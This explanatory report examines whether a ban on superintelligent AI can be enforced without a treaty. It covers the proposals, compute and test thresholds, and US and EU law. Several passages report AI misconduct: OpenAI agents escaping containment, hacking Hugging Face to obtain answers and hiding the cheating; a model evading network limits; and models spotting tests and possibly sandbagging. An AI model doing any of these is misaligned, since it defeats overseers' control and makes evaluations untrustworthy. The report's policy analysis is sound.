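# Whether a ban on AI systems above a capability threshold can be enforced without an international treaty

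## What would be banned and what enforcing it means

A ban on AI systems above a capability threshold would make it illegal to build or run AI whose abilities pass a set level. Most current proposals set that level at superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Supporters fear that nobody could control such a system and that it might disempower or kill humanity. Because the danger would cross borders, many of them want an international treaty. No such treaty exists, and no government has enacted a ban. It remains unclear how much of a ban one state or a group of states could enforce before there is a treaty.

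### The proposals

The best-known call for a ban is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists an unusual mix of names: the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than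 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. FLI also released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The poll is weak evidence of how voters would greet an actual law, because a campaigning organisation published it and few respondents will have thought much about the subject.

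The statement names no enforcer, test or penalty, and readers have interpreted it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The blogger TheZvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. A developer who could demonstrate safety might go ahead under Russell's reading, while TheZvi's would require an enforcer to judge risky steps before anyone knew what they would produce.

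Two other texts are more concrete. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The other text is a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty, which is designed around a coalition led by the United States and China.

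These documents would ban slightly different things. FLI's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble, which appears in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, sets the threshold at *essentially all* cognitive tasks, and Scher and colleagues write of AI substantially smarter than humans at *all* of them. A system that beat every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but could not manage a long negotiation might meet FLI's definition but not Scher and colleagues'.

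A capability threshold is the level of ability above which the law would forbid a system. Legislators could set it below superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop before any AI can automate AI research, because such a system might improve its successors within months or a few years. A lower threshold gives the enforcer a margin for error, but it also forbids more systems that people would like to use.

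### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers build such models in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in detail (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These stages determine what someone enforcing a ban could notice, and when.

The first and most expensive stage is pre-training. A model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight or parameter. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Developers feed the network text, images or other data, and software compares its predictions with the actual data and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode broad knowledge of language and the world. Pre-training takes weeks or months and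 uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the computing for a frontier training run cost about $500 million, and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model. They train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or reward it for good answers and penalise bad ones, until it does the jobs they want. This usually takes less computing than pre-training and more human labour. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes chips, and developers can now make a model more capable at this stage by letting it work through many intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues found that a growing share of recent progress has come from fine-tuning and from extra computing during inference. That complicates a ban, because a model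 that was under the threshold when its pre-training ended could pass it later without a second giant training run that anyone could detect.

Training takes so many chips because it requires so much arithmetic. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They rate chips in FLOP *per second*. The total for a training run is like the distance a car has driven, and a chip's rating is like the car's top speed.

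In mid-2026, the largest known training run in the data of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies do not always publish this figure, so larger runs have probably taken place. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Chips are usually compared with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. An "H100-equivalent" is computing power equal to one such chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on low-precision numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 5 × 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed. At half of it, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 100,000 of these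 chips would finish in about two months.

Those numbers are why most enforcement plans start with hardware. One person can carry an idea for a better training method in their head, but 100,000 chips need a supplier, a building and a great deal of electricity. The same numbers make it appealing to use a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, in place of a limit on its capability. An enforcer can estimate the size of a planned run before it starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The MIRI draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of Grok 4's total. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, because better methods keep getting more ability from the same amount of calculation.

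### Three tests of enforcement

A legislature can ban AI systems above a capability threshold without being able to enforce the ban. To be enforceable, the ban must pass three tests, which concern detection, timing and intervention.

Detection means someone with an interest in the rule learns of a violation. Violations are hardest to detect at an undeclared facility, a data centre whose existence or purpose the owner has not reported to the enforcer.

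Timing means that the enforcer learns of the violation before the forbidden system exists. Most laws don't need this, since a prosecutor who uncovers a fraud three years late can still punish the culprit and discourage others. But the ban's supporters believe that a finished superintelligence would itself be the catastrophe, or at least that nobody could be sure of preventing one after that point. Even on a less dramatic view, late enforcement is difficult because a trained model is a set of numbers that its owner can copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the owner publishes the weights, as the makers of open-weight models do, nobody can recall them. The enforcer therefore has to act while the developer is gathering chips, building the data centre, training or fine-tuning. A violator with more chips gives less warning during training, because the two-month run above would take only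 about ten days on 600,000 chips.

Intervention means being able to stop a project once it has been detected. At home, a state can use police and court orders. Abroad, its options are diplomacy, trade measures, sabotage and war. A ban can therefore fail even when detection is accurate and early. For example, a government might use satellite images to correctly identify the purpose of a rival's new data centre a year ahead, yet have no acceptable way to stop it.

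None of the tests has a yes-or-no answer. Tax laws and speed limits are useful even though states enforce them imperfectly. Enforcers differ in what share of violations they catch, how early they catch them, and how much trouble and expense they impose on those who try. But a ban on superintelligence can tolerate fewer violations than a speed limit can. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence developed in any country would threaten every other. If that is right, a single failure may undo years of success. If an enforcement system had a 95% chance of holding in any given year, independently of other years, it would have about a 60% chance of holding for ten years running and about a 21% chance of holding for thirty.

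Whether a ban succeeds also depends on whether it aims to delay a system or prevent it. Scarce chips, higher prices, or the closure of one illegal project may delay a forbidden system without ruling it out. The signatories of the October 2025 statement want to wait until certain conditions hold, and Scher and colleagues discuss delaying superintelligence, potentially for decades, while researchers learn to make it safe. For them, the value of a delay depends on how well researchers use it. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so by its standard a five-year delay would only postpone failure. When the leading country stops alone, the delay is limited by its lead time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability.

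### From national law to treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Unlike a national statute, which applies to everyone within a state's jurisdiction regardless of consent, it binds only the states that have consented to it.

A ban could rest on one country's law, an informal coalition, a political commitment or a treaty, in increasing order of international formality. In a one-country ban, a single state makes and enforces the ban under its own law. In an informal coalition, states coordinate their laws, export controls or sanctions without a binding agreement, and any of them can leave when it chooses. In a political commitment, governments publicly endorse a common text on the understanding that it creates no legal duty. The Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, is an example of a political commitment.

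The scale ranks arrangements by how firmly they bind in law, which is a poor guide to how well they work. A few states that together control the supply of advanced chips could obstruct a forbidden project more effectively than a treaty with a hundred members and no inspections. States can also combine these arrangements. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the American bill would direct the government to pursue international agreements, and a British bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026 would combine a domestic ban with a duty to champion one abroad.

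A treaty also doesn't create a police force. After ratification, each government still has to pass and apply its own laws against the companies on its soil, so a treaty ban requires a national ban in every member country. If a government breaks the treaty, the others can protest, suspend their own obligations, impose sanctions or, at the extreme, use force, but they could do much of that without a treaty. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, and most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. Governments can more readily give consent in advance, for instance to foreign inspectors inside a data centre, through a treaty than through weaker arrangements.

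Supporters of a ban disagree about how much international agreement it needs. Scher and colleagues hold that a halt must extend to every country, because otherwise only the cautious would stop. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* likewise treats an international prohibition as the only solution. Those who would begin with one country answer that its law would at least bind the companies within its reach, and that negotiations can follow. Sanders himself told the Associated Press that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately take cooperation with China, as nuclear arms control took a deal between Reagan and Gorbachev. Some think threats could replace agreement, because a government that expects its rivals to wreck a forbidden project has little reason to start one. Miotti would combine agreements and threats, using bilateral deals, "credible deterrence"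 and Western leverage over chips, with no global regulator. Opponents of a ban argue that no precise line separates superintelligence from the systems just below it, that a ban would hold back useful science and push some work underground, and that the United States would slow down while China did not. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities, give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think the race to superintelligence is worse.

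## Writing a threshold that can be tested

Opponents of a ban say that no precise line separates superintelligence from the systems just below it, which is a problem for whoever drafts the law. A company needs to know whether a project is legal before starting it, and a regulator who thinks the project is illegal has to convince a court. A drafter could describe the forbidden system by its general ability or the harm it could do, set a maximum score on capability tests, or limit the computation used in training. A description in words comes closest to what supporters of a ban fear, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a given system fits it. Computation is much easier to measure but only loosely related to danger. Test scores fall somewhere between the two.

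### The definition in the Sanders–Casar bill

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, they published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with a two-part definition of superintelligence. A system would qualify if it could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

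Almost every term in the first part of the definition is ambiguous. "Human" could mean a typical adult, a trained professional or the best specialist alive, and an AI that does accounts as well as a typical adult is much weaker than one that does them as well as an accountant. "A broad range" doesn't specify how many domains or how to count them, so mathematics might be one domain or fifty. The definition also doesn't specify time or cost, and a model might equal an expert on an hour's work but fall well behind on a month's. The word "match" includes systems that are no better than people. Researchers usually call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Scher and colleagues treat it as a separate stage that would probably come before superintelligence.

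Present models may already meet this definition, depending on how it is read. The best models of late 2026 outperform a typical adult at mathematics, programming, translation and most written exams, which a prosecutor could reasonably call a broad range. If the standard is instead a competent professional doing a whole job, they fall short in many fields because they are still unreliable at much of the work.

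The sponsors may have noticed the difficulty. The press release that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders issued on the same day as the summary describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher bar. By 23 September, when they introduced the bill, the definition covered an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The word "match" was gone, so an AI that only equals people no longer counts, and "most" is more demanding than "a broad range". The new wording is close to FLI's definition and is less likely to cover existing products. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, published while the bill was in committee, concluded that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But the revised definition still doesn't specify which humans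 the AI must outperform.

A court could probably apply the bill's threshold. Judges and juries apply loose standards such as "reasonable care" every day, with help from expert witnesses. But the bill carries prison terms, and the US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision about crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A jury would at least have measurements to help it decide whether an AI exceeds people in most domains, but deciding whether the AI could overthrow the government would require much the same guessing that the Court objected to.

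### Defining a system by the harm it could do

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, a corporate lawyer makes a broader case against this kind of definition, criticizing proposals to forbid whatever might lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that a ban defined by its outcome can't apply until that outcome has occurred, and by then nobody would be left to apply it. Law in other risky fields applies earlier. European regulators can fine a company for weak data security even if no intruder has exploited it, and US export law punishes the unlicensed supply of restricted software whatever the supplier intended. The lawyer wants an AI ban to work the same way by forbidding specific precursor abilities, such as autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception.

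Taken literally, the objection doesn't apply to the Sanders–Casar bill, which forbids systems that *could* disempower humanity, whether or not they have tried. But it still matters in practice, because nobody can safely demonstrate that an AI is able to disempower humanity. A prosecutor would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, so the law might as well name those lesser abilities to begin with.

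The main reply is that law works even though it is full of vague terms. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), TsviBT raised the problem of defining AGI and wondered how serious it was. The lawyer answers that society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter but might not survive a mistake about AGI. The prison sentence for murder also discourages people from coming close to breaking the law. The lawyer expects an AI ban to resemble product safety law instead, where companies budget for fines and hire counsel to find gaps, and cites multinationals that arrange their taxes to stop just short of evasion as an example of this behavior.

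This answer is weaker against the Sanders–Casar bill, because an executive who might go to prison has good reason to avoid building anything that an unclear definition might cover. But a vague definition mostly deters cautious developers. A developer who sincerely believes that a system is safe, or that it isn't superintelligent, will read the definition in their own favour. The broad definition therefore makes more sense as a backstop, for systems that get round a more precise rule, than as the only rule.

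The bill would also ban AI that meets a more precise set of criteria, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

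This is close to what the lawyer asked for, but it may cover too much. Any chatbot that can write a convincing phishing email has some capacity to deceive, so if that capacity is enough, the ban covers models that millions of people already use. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating. A workable version would have to say how much deception triggers the ban, in what circumstances, and how an examiner should measure it.

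### What a capability test can establish

A rule based on tests would name a set of tasks and forbid any model that scored above a certain mark. People would then argue about the meaning of "human performance" once, when experts chose the tasks and the mark, instead of in every court case.

An examiner can't test a model before it exists. A model's abilities emerge as software adjusts its weights, rather than being written in by programmers, and Scher and colleagues describe the resulting machinery as effectively opaque to human observers. Developers can forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's predictions of its training data, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills will emerge. The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to submit plans before development, as Roll Call notes, and such a plan can state the number of chips and the type of data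 but not the model's test score. Developers can test copies saved during training, which gives some warning, but fine-tuning and longer inference can still raise the finished model's abilities. Testing the finished model is too late if the law has to prevent the system from existing.

A test also shows only what a model did under particular conditions, and the model may be capable of much more. The result depends on the instructions, the software tools available, the time allowed and the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts will almost always fail a test that allows one attempt. But someone who can recognise a correct answer and runs the model 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting one. Training the model further on similar problems, or finding a better way to divide the work among several copies of it, might raise the success rate.

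A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. It shows that the model has the ability, provided that the answers weren't in its training data, whereas a low score might only mean that the examiner didn't try hard enough. This matters because under a ban a model would be legal if it scored low. The clause about systems that someone could "easily" modify deals with part of the problem, since it counts abilities that a small change would unlock. But the examiner then has to try the small changes and can't try them all.

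The ban would also give companies a reason to put less work into getting high scores from their models, since a high score would make the product illegal. Normally they put a lot of work into this. A regulator would need to run the tests itself, or pay someone independent to do so, with enough access to the model to get its best performance.

A threshold set at superintelligence is harder to test because it requires comparing the system with people. Someone has to recruit the people, decide how expert they must be and give them enough time and money to do their best. For tasks that no human can do, the examiner also needs answers that humans can check. Humans can check some proofs and computer programs, but not a plan for running a country's economy, and "most domains" surely includes work of that sort.

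Finally, models can often detect that a task may be a test, and some note this in their written reasoning. This matters most directly for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by respecting a restriction it could get around. If a model behaves better when it detects a possible test, the evaluation will make it look more trustworthy than it is.

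Test awareness bears only indirectly on capability tests, which measure whether a model *can* do something. A model that remarks on a possible test has not necessarily changed its behaviour, let alone concealed an ability. But examiners can no longer assume that the model is unaware of being tested. If a future model had goals that a high score would hinder, it could recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and its low score would look like any other. Test awareness is therefore a further reason to distrust low scores, though it does not make high scores less informative.

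### Limits on training compute

A regulator can test a compute threshold before a model is finished by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the planned run.

Drafters disagree widely about where to put the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, four of which give a figure for the limit. One is the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Three of the four also set a lower limit, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

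| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Forbidden above 10^19 FLOP per second; licence above 10^17 |
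| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Forbidden above 10^20 FLOP per second; licence above 10^18 |

The loosest prohibition allows a thousand times as much total computation as the strictest. At half their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, while 100,000 would need nearly four months to reach 10^27. Separate limits on processing speed slow down anyone trying to reach the prohibited total. Miotti and colleagues' maximum of 10^19 FLOP per second equals about 5,000 H100s, and at that speed a developer would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations. At Aguirre's maximum, the same run would take about four months, which leaves an enforcer much less time to act.

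Existing laws use similar thresholds for milder rules. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their rules for frontier models above 10^26 FLOP. A US Senate bill for a testing programme in the Department of Energy uses the same threshold, according to Congress Docket's summary. The Sanders–Casar bill's temporary pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and last until new rules arrive, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal uses 10^25 as the threshold for an outright ban.

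The choice of limit determines which recent models would be banned. Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is over all of these limits except 10^27. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10^24 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at about 5 × 10^24. Both would violate the MIRI draft's limit but no other prohibition in the table. A limit of 10^27 would have allowed all three models, and even a run twice the size of Grok 4's. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will double about every five months, so frontier runs would soon reach that limit too.

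Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for setting the limit so low. First, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. Second, they expect better algorithms and data to make a 10^24 model more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. But the limit would also stop developers from training new models of a kind the public already uses without catastrophe.

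Any compute threshold will forbid some large training runs that are harmless. A company might spend 10^25 operations on a model that forecasts the weather or generates video, or on a general model that performs poorly. The threshold will also allow some small runs that produce something dangerous, and more of them as training requires less compute. A developer can avoid much of the computation through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can also fine-tune an existing open-weight model. The MIRI draft's separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training is meant to prevent this. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, which brings back the problem of measuring capabilities.

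A threshold needs rules for counting operations. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 3 × 10^24, the total is over 10^25 although neither company's share is. Drafters also have to decide whether to count abandoned runs and the computation a stronger model uses to produce training data. The Senate bill counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training with whole numbers.

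The lawyer on LessWrong regards compute caps as a blunt proxy that politicians will choose because it is easy to measure, and that companies will then design around. Yet the lawyer's own models for a good rule include arms-control thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Like FLOP, these are quantities of an input and don't directly measure what a bomb could do. A compute threshold can be just as precise as a plutonium threshold, but someone has to keep revising it because the compute needed for a given AI ability has been falling quickly. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly with better design.

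### Using compute to decide which models to test

Several laws and bills use both compute and tests, because compute can be measured in advance and tests are a more direct measure of what a model can do. A training run above a certain size prompts the regulator to look at a model, and the regulator then uses further evidence to decide how to treat it. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The Senate bill would require the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations to join the Department of Energy's programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. Government testers would then examine the system and try to defeat its safeguards, and the developer could not deploy it without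 taking part in the programme.

This arrangement largely solves the problem of the harmless weather model, whose developer faces an examination but no ban. It doesn't catch a dangerous model that falls below the trigger, because nobody examines it. The trigger therefore has to be well below the scale at which anyone expects danger, which means the regulator has to examine more models. The MIRI draft would not let test results decide which training runs are banned. Coalition authorities would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and all larger runs would be illegal.

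Timing is still a weakness because the Senate bill restricts deployment, so a developer could finish a superintelligence and keep it on its own computers before anyone examined it. To enforce a ban on *building* one, the regulator would have to approve large runs before they begin, test saved copies at intervals, stop the run if the scores rise too far, and test again after fine-tuning. Even then, the regulator would be relying on low scores to let each run continue.

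Governments could adopt the compute part of this design in the same form without a treaty, and they have partly done so. The EU and the sponsors of an American bill chose a threshold of 10^25 operations, while two US states and a Senate bill chose 10^26. A limit on operations per second would be equally easy to copy. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress defined the data centres it covered by a maximum capacity of 10^20 operations, the same figure as Aguirre's upper limit on operations per second. Campaigners can also carry wording from one legislature to another. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drew up the British bill that Alex Sobel introduced, though bills of that type rarely become law. Governments would still need a common way to count operations, or the same model could be legal in one country and forbidden in the next.

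Tests are harder to align because two regulators can test the same model and get different scores if one allows more attempts, provides better tools or recruits less skilled people for comparison. The Senate bill provides for classified testing, which a foreign government could not repeat without access to the tests. Where results differ, companies have a reason to prefer the country with the easier test. Government testing institutes could reduce the differences by publishing a common procedure and testing some models jointly, neither of which requires a treaty.

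Countries have shared a technical threshold without a treaty before. The limit on missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, which the lawyer lists among the thresholds set by nuclear treaties, comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal understanding that members have applied to their own exports since 1987. Each member can do that by inspecting what its own companies want to sell. Enforcing a capability threshold would take more, because a government would also want to know what a rival's developers are training at home, and a common definition does not give it access to their models.

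## Enforcing the ban inside one country

A government has far more access to developers on its own soil than to those in a rival country. It can demand documents, send inspectors, freeze bank accounts and arrest executives without another country's permission. The United States is the most important case because most frontier developers operate there. To enforce a ban, its officials would have to identify the companies covered, learn of large training runs before they begin, inspect them, stop any that violate it and punish the people responsible.

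No federal statute requires AI developers to report a training run or get permission for one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's order of June 2026 only created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

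### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The Sanders–Casar bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban. Stan reports that the bill's pause on advanced AI would start immediately and end once the department is fully staffed and has set its rules. The pause would therefore take effect before the department existed, and the Justice Department would presumably have to enforce it in the meantime. A president could also prolong the pause by declining to appoint anyone to the department.

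After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. This would help officials identify the companies, but there could be many of them. A thousand H100s running at half their rated speed would reach the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in about four months, at a cost of about $8 million if each chip rents for $3 an hour. The department would therefore have to watch startups and hedge funds as well as the famous labs, and could find them most easily through the cloud companies and chip sellers that supply them.

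Companies would have to submit their plans and then get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage in between. However, the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that federal safety inspectors need a warrant if a business owner refuses them entry, except in closely regulated industries such as firearms dealing. Congress could avoid most disputes over entry by making access a condition of the charter.

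The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would be hard to confirm. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Officials could watch a company erase its servers and still not know whether someone had kept a copy.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business. The penalties also cover attempts, so prosecutors could act while a system was still in training. Prison is probably the more credible threat, because a government would hesitate to dissolve a company whose products millions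 of people use at work. Prosecutors have also been wary of destroying large firms since a 2002 conviction put the accounting firm Arthur Andersen out of business.

The bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Trump has resisted much milder oversight. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Less drastic bills have also made little progress. Senator Josh Hawley's bill for a testing programme in the Department of Energy would fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying, but Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on the bill since it went to committee in September 2025. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would produce only voluntary guidelines, according to Common Dreams.

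Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Their support won't change many votes, but it could help with enforcement, because a company can't train a frontier model without many engineers, and any of them could report an illegal training run.

### What current laws can stop

Several American states and the European Union already regulate frontier developers. Most of these laws require disclosure, and none requires a developer to get permission before training.

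| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | None |
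| EU AI Act | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Can take a model off the EU market, but no clear power over training |
| Hawley bill | Proposed | Federal testing before deployment | Can block deployment only |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Proposed | Plans before development; charter; approval before deployment | Yes |

New York requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue could therefore be exempt. The fines are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation, or about 0.2% of the $500 million that the computing for a frontier run has cost. Even Hawley's daily fine, at its minimum rate, would add only about $60 million to the cost of a two-month run. *Illinois Raises the Bar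 on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required. The audits would give officials better evidence, but a company could pass one while building a system the ban would forbid.

The EU AI Act has the longest reach because it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trains it. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. American companies that want European customers therefore have to comply, and the EU needed no treaty with the United States to require this. But the EU's leverage comes from sales, so a developer that kept a model out of Europe, or used it only for its own research, would have much less to fear. The Act also largely excludes research and development before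 a model reaches the market.

Officials can also sue under general law. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A judge can order a company to stop illegal conduct, which might include some kinds of training. But the state must first show that the company broke an existing law, and building a very capable model isn't itself an offence.

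### Watching a developer and stopping a run

OpenAI's actions in 2026 are the best evidence of how quickly a developer can notice a problem and stop. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In August it paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

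In September another research model got round the internet restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI's monitoring system caught it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October.

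OpenAI has built a central system for halting research jobs, called Control Room. Every job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model must get Control Room's permission before generating any output. Once someone orders a halt, the job stops making progress within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models can't generate anything until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

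A developer can stop a run almost immediately once it decides to, but deciding is harder. Much of September's delay came from confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Control Room also works by blocking a model's output. That would halt reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and software rewards the good ones. It might not halt pre-training, which doesn't depend on generated answers, though anyone with access to the building could cut the power. The main limitation for a regulator is that OpenAI owns the system and chose when to pause and resume. A company that wanted to break the ban could leave Control Room unused or run the forbidden job outside it. A regulator would need the legal authority to order a halt and a way to confirm that Control Room covered every large job.

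Outside inspectors have begun work at two companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and compared them with the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

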